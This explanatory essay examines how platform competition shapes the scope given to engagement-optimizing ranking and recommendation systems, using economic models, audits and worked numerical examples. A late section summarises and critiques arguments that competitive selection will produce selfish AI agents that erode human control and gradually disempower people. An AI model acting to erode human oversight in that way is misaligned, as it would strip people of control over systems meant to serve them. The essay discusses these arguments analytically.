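# Competition Between Platforms and the Freedom Given to Engagement-Optimizing Systems

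## What platforms hand over to learning systems

Most large online platforms let software decide what each person sees. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, programs that learn from users' behaviour pick and order the posts, place the advertisements and time the notifications. In a chatbot, a learned model writes the reply. Much of this software is designed to raise engagement, meaning measured use of a service, such as clicks, time spent, replies or return visits. An engagement system is software that learns from users' behaviour what to show, send or say to raise engagement.

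Firms differ in how much they let learning systems decide. Competition may be one reason to let them decide more, since a platform that restricts its software may lose users to one that does not. Judging whether that explanation is right, and whether any law or agreement has had the opposite effect, requires looking at what particular firms did with particular products. It also requires knowing how the firms earn money and how the software works.

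### Money from attention

An advertising-funded platform is free to users and charges advertisers to reach them. Economists call this a two-sided market because one firm serves two groups that need each other. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). An average of 3.64 billion people used its apps each day in September, so advertising revenue was about $17 per daily user for the quarter, or 19 cents a day.

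Roughly, advertising revenue is a product of four numbers:

revenue = users × posts viewed per user × ads per post × price per ad

Ad load is the number of ads per post or per minute. If people view more posts while the ad load and the price per ad stay the same, revenue rises in proportion. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that ad impressions (single showings of an ad) rose 10% in the quarter and the average price per ad rose 14%. These increases compound to about 25%, which matches the reported 26% growth, allowing for rounding.

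Learning systems work on several of these terms at once. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, said that quarter's ranking and product changes raised views of unpaid posts and videos on Facebook by 7% and had the largest quarterly revenue effect of any Facebook launches in two years. Li also described software that predicts when a person is most open to an ad and shows it then. In the second half of 2025, moving ads between users and sessions on Facebook earned nearly four times as much as raising the ad load did.

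### How a feed gets its order

An engagement system follows much the same steps each time someone opens a feed. It selects perhaps a thousand candidate posts from many millions and predicts how likely the user is to react to each one in various ways. It combines these predictions into a single score for each post, shows the posts that score highest, and records what the user does next. The firm then retrains the predictor on those records, so the posts the system shows affect the data it later learns from.

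In the code that X (2026), formerly Twitter, published for its "For You" feed, one component fetches posts from accounts the user follows, another searches the rest of the platform for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and a model built on the company's Grok language model predicts engagement for both sets together. Each post's final score is a weighted combination of these predictions. The release is incomplete, and *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questioned whether it would bring much clarity about what X promotes. The general design is still common enough to be worth working through by hand.

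In this example, which uses invented numbers, a platform has three candidate posts to show one user. For each post, it predicts the chance of a click, the chance of a reply, and the expected minutes of viewing.

| Post | Click | Reply | Minutes | Score with weights 1, 1, 0.05 | Score with weights 1, 20, 0.05 | Score with weights 1, 1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend asks for advice on moving house | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.185 | **1.325** | 0.410 |
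| Teasing headline about a celebrity | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.4 | **0.330** | 0.520 | 0.510 |
| Stranger's cooking video | 0.15 | 0.005 | 2.0 | 0.255 | 0.350 | **1.155** |

The predictions are the same in all three scoring columns. When replies and time have low weights, the headline ranks first because of its predicted clicks. Raising the reply weight from 1 to 20 puts the friend's question first, though any weight above 3.9 is enough. Raising the weight on minutes instead puts the cooking video first. Someone at the company picks these weights, and the choice can matter more than the accuracy of the predictions.

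Real weights can be lopsided. When Twitter published an earlier version of its code in 2023, a former Facebook data scientist found the weights in an accompanying file. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reported that, taken at face value, a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original poster answered as 75 retweets.

### Testing a change

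To decide whether the reply-heavy weights are an improvement, the platform would usually run an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. Suppose one million users keep the old weights and another million get the new ones. Within a week, 600,000 of the first group (60.00%) and 601,500 of the second (60.15%) come back. The difference is 0.15 percentage points, but some difference could arise by chance even if the new weights had no effect.

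The standard error measures how large such chance differences tend to be. For two groups of size *n* with return rates *p* and *q*, it is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n ]

which here is about 0.069 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs roughly two standard errors (1.96, to be exact) either side of the estimate, so from 0.01 to 0.29 points. Zero lies outside it, just. If the firm launches any change whose interval lies wholly above zero, and nothing else it watches has become worse, the new weights go to everyone. With only 10,000 users in each group the same difference would have an interval from about −1.2 to +1.5 points, and nobody could tell whether the change helped or hurt.

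Large platforms care about effects this small. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li said that the biggest ranking improvement the company had ever shipped in one release for Reels, Instagram's short videos, raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Li gave no margin of error. Instagram has two billion daily users, so even at one session each, that would be three million more sessions a day.

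Two things about these tests matter later. A launch rule like the one above will let through a useless change about once in 40 tries, by luck, and a firm that runs thousands of tests will ship some duds. More importantly, testing is itself a way of optimizing. Engineers propose variants and users' measured behaviour picks the survivors, so even a platform whose ranking formula contains no machine learning at all can drift a long way towards whatever its launch measure counts. (The measure, or weighted set of measures, that decides launches is the overall evaluation criterion.)

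### Engagement and stated preference

Clicks and minutes are measurable proxies for something the firm or the user cares about. Ziv Epstein, first author of a study of feed ranking described by Stanford University (2026), summed up the platforms' position as "engagement equals values" but thought the matter less simple. The most direct evidence of how far engagement and values can differ comes from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025).

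In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions the author expressed, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about that side.

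The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest-first tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings among the newest-first tweets). They also expressed more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about their own opponents, by 0.17. Across all tweets, readers slightly preferred the ranked selection, by 0.06, but among political tweets they preferred the newest-first selection, by 0.18.

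For most content in the audit, engagement ranking did about as well as chronological order, or slightly better. Politics was the exception, because the ranking favoured angry political tweets that readers said they would rather not see. The audit therefore does not prove that engagement ranking in general gives people what they do not want. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked timeline increased time spent on the platform. A firm that based its launch decision on time spent alone would have kept the ranking without learning that readers objected to those tweets.

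Milli and colleagues also found drawbacks in selecting tweets by what people say they want. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that person most wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the other political side dropped out, along with the attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

The study is a snapshot, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The ranking also influences the newest-first timeline, because people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. For lasting effects, the study cites an experiment in which changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months did not measurably change how they felt about their political opponents.

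A later experiment took on the harder problem of reducing hostile content without making the platform less enjoyable. Researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, and one designed to show less of the most prolific posters and fewer posts likely to be toxic (Northwestern University, 2026). Over two months and about 20 million posts, the redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. However, people could enjoy a platform just as much while spending less time on it, which would leave less room for ads.

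All of these comparisons more or less treat the supply of posts as fixed. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models how creators change their posts in response to the platform. Each creator chooses how much quality and how much trickery to put into a post. Both raise engagement, but trickery takes less effort. Users like quality, dislike tricks, and skip any post that would leave them worse off than doing something else. The platform shows each user the most engaging post that the user would accept. If all users are alike, a creator who wants to win has an incentive to add tricks until the post is only just worth opening, which cancels the benefit users would have gotten from its quality. In some cases users end up worse off than if the platform had picked acceptable posts at random. An A/B test would probably miss this effect, because creators respond to the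 whole platform and both test groups draw on the same posts.

### Optimization scope

The ranking system described so far has little freedom. It can reorder posts that people have written, using a formula that other people have set. Optimization scope here means how much a firm leaves to a learning system. It has five parts: the objective (what the system's score counts), the action space (the options it may choose between), the data (what it may learn from), the time horizon (how far ahead consequences count towards the score), and the human checks (the points at which a person can stop or change what it does).

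| System | Objective | Action space | Data | Time horizon | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, e.g. newest first | None; a person wrote the rule | One order | Posting times | None | People write every line |
| Supervised ranking | Weighted predictions of reactions | Orders of existing posts | Logs of past reactions | Usually the next reaction | People set weights and approve releases |
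| Bandit | Result of each choice | A menu, e.g. ten notification texts | Results of its own trials | One step | People write the menu |
| Reinforcement learning | Total reward over a sequence | A menu, used repeatedly | Sequences of choices and results | A session, or weeks | People set the reward and test the trained system |
| Model that writes its own content | Ratings, replies or later use | Any text or image it can produce | Ratings, conversations, usage | One reply or many | People test samples; filters screen output |

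A supervised ranker learns from a log of past choices, whereas a bandit is also designed to try new ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people opened one notification text and 3 of 40 opened another. The second rate is higher, 7.5% against 5%, but it is based on very few people. A bandit will send the second text to more people, partly to get a better estimate of its open rate, and then shift traffic towards whichever text does better, without anyone approving each shift.

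Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding actions that lead to higher scores over time. Suppose a misleading video gets five minutes of viewing today but puts the user off coming back tomorrow, while a good one gets three minutes today and three tomorrow. A system scored only on today's minutes picks the misleading video. If tomorrow's minutes count at 90% of today's, the good video scores 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 against the misleading video's 5, so the system picks the good one. Counting future viewing serves the user in this case, but the same calculation could equally reward a system for building a habit that the user would rather not have.

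The last row of the table differs from the others in what the system chooses. It does not specify how the system learns, since a firm can also train a writing model by reinforcement learning. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the change on the company's July 2026 call. Meta's feeds had so far drawn on posts from friends, followed accounts and strangers, and its new image and video models would add what he called a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content."

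How open-ended such a system is is a matter of degree. Choosing and ordering ten posts out of 1,500 allows about 10³¹ different feeds. A reply of 100 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁴⁷⁰, most of them gibberish. No one could check all the possibilities in either case. The practical difference is that a person wrote every post in the feed, and a moderator could have looked at it beforehand, whereas the reply did not exist until the user asked.

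A platform can also give a learning system more freedom in one respect without doing so in others. X's engineers wrote, in a description reposted by HackerNoon, that they had removed "every single hand-engineered feature," meaning the signals people had chosen to compute, and now relied on the model to infer what is relevant from a user's history. This gives the model more control over how data is used, but its objective is still a weighted sum of predicted reactions. At Meta, Li said that agents built on language models now help test ranking changes, so software does some of the checking, even if an engineer still approves the launch. Some changes instead give users more control, such as Instagram now letting them adjust their own recommendations with instructions in plain language.

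### Stronger, wider, or driven by rivals

Three questions about a change to a platform's software are easy to confuse: whether optimization became stronger, whether its scope widened, and whether competition caused the change. Optimization becomes stronger when the system gets better at the same task. Meta's Reels release mostly did this by using a faster and better predictor to choose among the same videos, though it also widened the scope slightly by using more of each person's history. Generated posts clearly widen the range of actions available to the system, whether or not they raise engagement.

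Neither change is evidence of competition. A platform with no rivals would also want 0.15% more sessions, because it too sells advertising, and firms adopt better models when computing gets cheaper or a research team succeeds. Showing that rivalry was the cause would require managers' documents that name a competitor, a change that closely follows a rival's gains, or a comparison with a similar firm under less competitive pressure. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform optimizing for engagement may fail to keep its users in a competitive market. If so, rivalry could eventually lead firms to restrict such a system.

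## What economic theory predicts when platforms compete for attention

Economists first studied rivalry between platforms as a question about prices. In 2003 Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole showed that in a two-sided market the split of a charge matters as well as its total. If a payment-card network moves ten cents of its fee from shoppers to shops, it collects the same sum on each purchase, but the number of purchases can change. Mark Armstrong's 2006 model gives a rule for the split. For a social media platform it comes to roughly this:

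price to users = cost of serving a user − what one more user is worth to advertisers + a markup for market power

Meta earns about $17 a quarter in advertising revenue per daily user, which is a rough stand-in for the middle term. If serving that user cost $6 and market power allowed a markup of $5, the price would be −$6, and Meta would pay people to log in. The platform would then fill up with accounts whose owners only wanted the money, so in practice the price stops at zero, and rivals that already charge nothing have to compete for users in some other way.

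They can show fewer ads. Simon Anderson and Stephen Coate, writing about broadcasting in 2005, treated advertising as a price that viewers pay in nuisance. In a stripped-down version of their model, two channels compete for viewers who each watch only one of them. An ad costs a viewer γ cents' worth of annoyance, and the most devoted fan of a channel would put up with *t* cents' worth of extra annoyance before switching. If devotion varies evenly across the audience, channel 1's share of it is

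½ + γ(a₂ − a₁) / 2t

where a₁ and a₂ are the two ad loads. When every ad earns the same amount per viewer, both channels settle on a load of t/γ. With γ at 1 cent and *t* at 12 cents, that means 12 ads an hour. If the channels grow more alike and *t* falls to 6, it means 6. Closer rivalry lowers the ad load here, though this isn't a general law: Anderson and Martin Peitz later showed that a new entrant can increase ad clutter on every platform.

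Extra ads make people less willing to join a platform and less willing to spend time on it, so a platform that wants more of their time has two reasons to show fewer ads. Features that hold attention can affect the two differently. For example, a feed full of arguments may make people regret having an account but still keep them scrolling for longer. Competition could therefore lead a platform to show fewer ads and more arguments.

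### A service that is hard to put down

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, built a model around that divergence. There is one user and some number of platforms, each of which chooses how addictive to make its service, a number *d* of zero or more. The user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, and then divides her attention among them. Spending attention *a* on a platform with addictiveness *d* gives her utility u(a, d), which

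- rises with *a*, but by less and less;
- falls as *d* rises;
- rises faster with each extra unit of attention when *d* is higher.

She subtracts C from the total, where C is the value of what she forgoes, such as work or sleep, for all the attention she gives. Her total attention cannot exceed A. A platform's payoff is the attention it receives.

Addictiveness makes a platform worse to join and harder to leave. Ichihashi and Kim motivate this with habit, since someone who has grown used to a service needs some use of it to feel normal. They assume that a far-sighted self decides which platforms to join, foreseeing that short-sighted later selves will decide how long to scroll. The model suits a person who stays off a platform because she knows she would overuse it, but not someone who can join and then use it in moderation.

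Competition has two opposite effects. If another service is available, a user gives up less by refusing to join this one, so a platform must keep *d* low enough to be worth joining. But once she has joined several platforms, each can take attention from the others by raising its own *d*. Economists call this business stealing, which means gaining attention or sales from rivals without enlarging the total.

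The example uses u = 1 − e^(−(a−d)) and C = 0.5a. The user's utility is negative until she has spent d units of attention, and positive after that. On a single platform, she stops when the marginal utility of attention falls to its marginal cost of 0.5, at a = d + ln 2, or about d + 0.693.

Suppose first that her limit is 0.6. Even at *d* = 0 she would like to spend 0.693, so a monopolist already gets all the attention she can give and sets *d* to zero. Her surplus is 1 − e^(−0.6) − 0.3 = 0.151.

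Now put two platforms in the same market. She divides her attention so that the last unit is worth the same on both, which requires

a₁ = (A + d₁ − d₂) / 2

If both start at zero, each gets 0.30. If one raises its *d* to 0.07, it gets 0.335 and its rival drops to 0.265. The rival responds, and both end up at 0.30 again with a worse service. They stop only when she is on the point of dropping one of them, that is, when joining both is worth exactly what joining one is worth:

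2(1 − e^(d−0.3)) − 0.3 = 1 − e^(d−0.6) − 0.3

The solution is d = 0.070, and it leaves her a surplus of 0.112, less than under monopoly.

With an attention limit of 1, the ranking reverses. At *d* = 0 she would leave some of her attention unused, so a monopolist raises *d* to 1 − ln 2 = 0.307, where she uses all of it and her surplus is zero. Two rivals can't raise *d* that far because she could drop one and keep the other. They settle at 0.163, which leaves her a surplus of 0.072. She is better off with two rivals than with a monopolist once the limit exceeds about 0.81.

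| Who runs the service | Addictiveness, limit 0.6 | User's surplus, limit 0.6 | Addictiveness, limit 1 | User's surplus, limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One platform | 0 | 0.151 | 0.307 | 0 |
| Two rival platforms | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.163 | 0.072 |
| Two platforms with one owner | 0 | 0.218 | 0 | 0.287 |

The bottom row comes from another comparison in Ichihashi and Kim. Adding a second platform creates rivalry, but it also gives the user a second service to enjoy. To isolate the effect of rivalry, they ask what the same two platforms would do if they bundled their services and maximized joint profit. A joint owner gains nothing by moving the user's attention from one service to the other, and the two services give the user plenty of uses for a single unit of attention, so *d* stays at zero. At a limit of 1, a second platform therefore helps the user even though the rivalry hurts her. At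 a limit of 2, joint ownership is no better for her than rivalry, because she gets no surplus under either.

These results depend heavily on three assumptions. If the user could join only one platform, competition would drive addictiveness to zero, because nobody would pick the more addictive of two services and neither platform could take attention from the other afterwards. If the features that hold attention also make the service better, competition improves quality whatever the limit. The monopolist's choice of zero also depends on how ties are broken. At a limit of 0.6 it earns the same at several levels of *d*, and Ichihashi and Kim assume it picks the one the user likes best. That assumption is unnecessary if raising *d* costs the monopolist anything, because it then earns more by leaving *d* at zero.

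The limit A can be a literal number of hours, but a low A can also represent a world in which addictive features move people's time between apps without adding much to the total. The prediction therefore depends on facts such as whether the time people gave to TikTok as it grew came from Instagram or from sleep.

### Curfews, caps and subscriptions

A curfew lowers A by law, as South Korea did for young gamers in 2011. With one platform, a limit set at what the user would spend on a service with no addictive features (0.693 in the example) gives her the best possible outcome, because the platform gains nothing from a higher *d*. With two or more platforms, no limit on total use can achieve that outcome, because they still compete over how she divides her attention. Ichihashi and Kim prove that some curfew will still lower addictiveness and leave her better off if she has attention to spare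 at the outset and platforms can change *d* at no cost. In the example, two rivals facing a user with more than 2 units of attention both set *d* at 0.307 and leave her no surplus. A curfew at 1 raises her surplus to 0.072, and one at 0.6 raises it to 0.112.

They also consider a separate limit on each platform, set at the amount a user would choose if nothing were addictive. This also removes the stealing and brings *d* to zero. Users wouldn't achieve the same by limiting themselves, because one person's limit doesn't change how a platform designs its service. In the model, everyone therefore keeps the highest limit available, even though they would all gain from lowering it together.

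Platforms can be stuck in a similar way. In the duopoly with a limit of 0.6, each platform gets 0.30 of her attention whether both set *d* at zero or at 0.07. If addictive features cost money to develop, both platforms spend more at 0.07 without gaining any attention. Ichihashi and Kim add such a cost, which rises ever more steeply with *d*, and use κ for its overall size. When κ is above some threshold κ\*, competing platforms choose more addictiveness than would maximize their joint profit. Capping all platforms at the joint-profit level then raises every platform's profit and the user's surplus.

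When κ is below the threshold, the platforms' joint profit is highest at a level of addictiveness above what competition produces, so a cap that suited them would not help the user. The result also assumes that every platform obeys the cap. Each would gain by going slightly above it while the others complied, and any real agreement between companies has to solve this problem.

Platforms that earn a flat fee and nothing from attention, as Netflix does without ads, set *d* to zero and compete on price. Users can still be worse off. Suppose there are at least two platforms, and spending attention is no burden to users but they have a fixed amount of it. Each platform then charges a fee equal to all the value its service adds to the user's total. An addictive service adds less, because a user who quit it could spend the freed time on another service that is just as absorbing, so its owner has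 to leave her more of the value. This result depends on her being free to quit.

### Does market power permit addictive design?

The opposing view is that platforms can use addictive design because they lack competitors. James Rosenquist, Fiona Scott Morton and Samuel Weinstein argued in 2020 that addictive technology should be treated as an antitrust problem. In another 2020 paper, which Ichihashi and Kim quote, Scott Morton and David Dinielli list "addictive and exploitative content" among the reductions in quality that Facebook's market power allows. On this account, a dominant platform is like any monopolist that lets its product deteriorate, except that the deterioration brings in more advertising.

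The example with a limit of 1 is a case of this, so the two camps disagree more about the facts than the logic. The market-power view fits best when users have time to spare and addictive features are cheap to add. When these features are expensive enough, Ichihashi and Kim find that competition between existing platforms makes things worse at any limit. Both sides assume that users can tell an addictive service from a healthy one and will leave the addictive one if they have an alternative.

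*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a dominant incumbent platform faces an entrant that users would like less if both showed the same content. Each platform chooses what share of its feed to fill with harmful content, defined as content that lowers users' well-being but makes them stay longer. Each user joins one platform. A fraction ρ of users, called rational, consider the harm when choosing a platform. The rest, called naive, ignore the harm when choosing but suffer from it just as much.

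In a numerical version of the model, a user of the incumbent platform spends 6 + 2h units of time there, where *h* is the harmful share of content, and gets a true benefit of 10 − 15h + h². If all the content is harmful, each naive user spends 8 units of time and gets a benefit of −4, while rational users stay away. To keep rational users too, a monopolist must lower *h* to 0.70, where the benefit is zero, and it then gets 7.4 units from every user. This is worth doing if more than about 7.5% of users are rational, since 8(1 − ρ) is then less than 7.4, where ρ is the share of rational users.

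An entrant makes rational users harder for the incumbent to keep. In this example, the entrant can offer them a benefit of 3.25 by showing no harmful content. To match that, the incumbent must lower h to 0.46, which brings in only 6.9 units per user and is worthwhile only if more than about 13.4% of users are rational.

| Rational users | Incumbent as a monopolist | Incumbent facing an entrant |
|---|---|---|
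| 5% | All harmful; naive users at −4 | All harmful; naive users at −4 |
| 10% | 70% harmful; everyone at 0 | All harmful about 95% of the time; naive users then at −4 |
| 20% | 70% harmful; everyone at 0 | 46% harmful; everyone at 3.25 |

In the middle row, competition causes the harm. Without an entrant, the incumbent would have moderated its feed to keep all users. When the entrant competes for the careful users, the incumbent mostly gives them up and concentrates on the careless ones. The platforms randomize in this range, because any fixed choice by one would give the other a reason to change. The careful users gain little from having another platform, since the entrant knows they have nowhere else to go and adds harmful content until its platform is barely worth joining.

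A regulator who strengthens the entrant, for example by making users' data portable, could therefore reduce harmful content or increase it. When 10% of users are rational and the entrant is very weak, the incumbent keeps every user, and small improvements in the entrant force it to show less harmful content. Once the entrant improves past a certain point, the incumbent stops trying to keep everyone, and the share of harmful content jumps. If the entrant catches up completely and enough users are rational, there is an equilibrium with no harmful content. Warning labels and other efforts to make more users rational also improve the feeds, but they may let the incumbent take the whole market. A legal limit on harmful content has a similar side effect.

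The percentages come from made-up parameters, so 13.4% is not an estimate. An earlier version, *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025), cites evidence that up to 60% of social media users have problems of self-control. If the other 40% chose platforms with the harm in mind, competition would be good for users on these parameters. But people who can control their scrolling haven't necessarily compared how harmful two apps are before signing up, and I&K's account of habit shows that someone can fully foresee a problem and still have it.

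### When the platforms choose learning algorithms

In the models so far, each platform chooses a single variable. In *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022), two platforms each choose a bandit algorithm, which tries options and learns from the results. Users then pick the platform on which they expect the best recommendations over time. Each platform wants as many users as possible, and the model assumes no conflict between what engages users and what is good for them. Under these assumptions, one would expect competition to serve users well.

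When platforms compete for a single user, the user chooses the one with the better algorithm, so in equilibrium at least one platform offers the best algorithm and the user gets the benefit of it. With many users, this can fail because an algorithm's value also depends on how much user data it has to learn from. Suppose the best algorithm is worth 10 to each user when everyone is on the same platform, but only 6 to someone who uses it alone. If everyone is on a platform whose inferior algorithm gives them 8, nobody will switch alone to a platform with the best algorithm, where they would start at 6. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that any value from 6 to 10 can persist in this way, so competition guarantees users only the 6 they would get as the platform's sole customer.

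Sharing data between platforms, a seemingly obvious remedy, leads them to experiment too little. A user who is given an uncertain option risks a worse result, while everyone else benefits from what the platform learns. When all the data is pooled, each user therefore prefers a platform that leaves the experiments to its rival. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that in a simple case with one safe option and one risky one, every symmetric equilibrium falls short of the best possible outcome.

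A rival's addictiveness can push a platform to treat its users better. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models an app that weighs the revenue from each item it shows against the item's effect on the user's satisfaction, which determines how likely the user is to keep coming. A user who has left is less likely to come back than a current user is, and a more addictive rival widens that gap. This lowers the app's earnings, but in some cases it also gives the app more reason to keep people satisfied, because it loses more revenue when someone leaves. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) reports a small simulation in which competing recommenders generally left a simple model society better off than a single engagement maximizer did. The users were nodes in a network playing a cooperation game,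 and the simulation measured engagement by how often they changed neighbours, so the result is weak evidence about real platforms such as Instagram.

### Delegation as a threat to rivals

All these models concern how hard or how well a firm competes for attention. They leave out why a firm would hand that decision to someone or something else. One reason, which John Vickers gave in 1985, is that a delegate whose goals differ from the owner's can deter competitors. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) worked out this idea for owners who write contracts with managers.

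Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 − Q, where Q is their combined output, and each has a unit cost of 10. If both managers maximize profit, each firm produces 30 units, the price is 40 and each firm earns 30 × 30 = 900.

If one owner now pays its manager a bonus of 22.5 for every unit sold, and the rival knows it, the manager behaves as if each unit cost 10 − 22.5 = −12.5 to make, and produces 45. The rival's best response is to cut its output to 22.5. The price drops to 32.5, and profits before the bonus are 45 × 22.5 = 1,012.5 for the firm with the bonus and 506.25 for the other. The owner can recover the bonus through a lower salary, so it costs nothing overall. The owner gains by having a manager who doesn't maximize profit. Announcing an output of 45 would not have achieved this, because once the rival had cut back, 45 would not be the owner's most profitable output.

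The rival's owner can do the same sum, of course.

| Incentives | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner pays a sales bonus | 30 and 30 | 40 | 900 and 900 |
| Only one does (22.5 per unit) | 45 and 22.5 | 32.5 | 1,012.5 and 506.25 |
| Both do (18 per unit) | 36 and 36 | 28 | 648 and 648 |

Both owners would prefer the outcome in the top row, but neither can bring it about alone. An owner who dropped the bonus while the other kept it at 18 would make a profit of 576 instead of 648.

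If firms compete on price, the advice to owners reverses. Suppose each firm sells 100 − 2p + r units, where *p* is its own price and *r* its rival's. Ordinary profit-maximizing managers would charge 40 and earn 1,800 each. A manager with a sales bonus would cut the price, and the rival would respond by cutting its own, which would reduce the first firm's profit. So each owner does better to penalize sales, by about 4 per unit here. The managers then charge about 42.7, each knowing the other will follow, and profits rise to about 1,874. The advice reverses because a rival cuts its output when a firm expands, but raises its price when the firm raises its own. Fershtman and Judd find that managers get more than the marginal profit on extra output when firms compete on quantity, and less when they compete on price. Sklivas describes the outcome as closer to perfect competition in the first case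 and closer to collusion in the second.

Even this pattern depends on what contracts can contain. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) shows that if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives, for example by also tying pay to the rival's profit, the result is the same whether firms compete on price or quantity. There is little empirical evidence. Chopin, in *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, estimated managers' pay contracts and did not confirm the strategic predictions, finding that most firms reward managers for higher profits.

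A ranking system that puts a heavy weight on minutes of use is rather like a manager with a sales bonus. But the strategic effect requires rivals to know the system's objective and believe it won't change. Most platforms keep their ranking formulas secret, and an engineer can change a weight in an afternoon, so the formula is a poor commitment. It is also unclear which of the two cases applies. In Banchio and colleagues' model, a platform that shows more harmful content leads its rival to show more as well, much as one firm's price increase leads another to raise its prices, so a delegate that softened the rivalry in that model would do so by making users worse off.

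The bonus also changes only the objective, which is one of the five parts of optimization scope. Both managers still choose an output, as the owners would have done. A firm may widen the other four parts simply because software can choose among a million posts, which a person can't do.

### Does competition force firms to hand decisions to AI?

Several writers on AI risk make much broader claims about competition. Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2024) that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may come to dominate AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies that erode human control. In his account, companies and armed forces drive this selection by competing to automate human work and keeping the systems that serve them best, even if no one wants the result. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025)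 that decision-makers at all levels will soon face pressure to reduce human involvement, because machines will be more competitive in almost every role. They add that once institutions no longer need people's work, they will have less reason to look after people's interests.

An early criticism, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), asked why Hendrycks had made his argument only in words when evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models. More recently, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objected that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress, and that in one of them people let AI systems run society without ever challenging them.

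The models of attention can stand in for part of what is missing. Consider a platform that could give its software wider scope, and four effects on its profit:

- *g*, the gain it would make even with no rivals, from lower costs or longer total use;
- *s*, the business it would take from rivals that hold back;
- *c*, the cost it would bear in any case, such as fines, mistakes and people who give up on such services altogether;
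- *l*, the business it would lose to rivals because some users dislike the change.

A monopolist widens the scope if g is greater than c. A firm whose rivals hold back widens it if g + s is greater than c + l. Competition changes the decision only when these two conditions give different results. With g = 2, s = 4, c = 3 and l = 1, a monopolist would decline, but a competitor that went first would gain 2. Once its rivals follow, the stealing and the defections cancel out, and every firm is 1 worse off than at the start. A firm that then went back alone would be 3 worse off than at the start. This is the trap that Hendrycks and Kulveit et al. have in mind. With g = 4, s = 1, c = 3 and l = 3, the monopolist goes ahead and the competitor doesn't.

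The argument that competition forces delegation holds only if *s* is larger than *l*. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, *s* is large when people use several apps and have little attention to spare, but *l* is larger if each person picks a single app. In Banchio and colleagues' model, *l* depends on how many users notice the harm, and noticing isn't enough to make *l* large if a rival can exploit those users too. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, users hardly switch platforms, so both terms are small. This is a particular problem for the evolutionary version of the claim, because selection requires firms with inferior software to lose users, and in this model a firm with enough data can keep all of its users even if its software is inferior.

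The models therefore support a conditional claim, well short of a general law of competition. None of them includes action space or human checks as something a firm chooses, and none covers governments, armies, or what happens to institutions that no longer need human labour.

They do suggest which limits companies might accept. When *c* is greater than *g* and rivalry alone keeps the practice going, a limit that binds everyone raises every firm's profit, so firms have reason to ask for one. When *g* is greater than *c*, the same limit costs them all money, and they have reason to oppose it. Harm to users affects these incentives only through *c* or *l*, and it adds little to either when users don't notice the harm or have nowhere better to go.

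## Bing and Google Search: choosing changes by experiment

Microsoft launched the search engine Bing in 2009 to compete with Google. By 2013 Bing was running more than 250 A/B tests on a typical day, and almost every visitor was in about 15 of them at once. Kohavi (2013), in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, put the number of possible combinations at 30 billion, so two people typing the same query were probably using slightly different versions of Bing.

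The case for so much testing is that people are bad at predicting what will work. Fewer than a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, and the share was even lower at Bing. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, quote an estimate that Google ran about 12,000 experiments in 2009, of which only about 10% led to business changes.

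At Bing, developers and program managers proposed the changes. Bing tested a new feature on a small group, then on about 10% of users. Software emailed the owners of a test that was going badly and automatically shut down the most harmful tests. Bing then decided whether to launch or drop the idea based on the overall evaluation criterion, so whoever chose the criterion influenced every launch.

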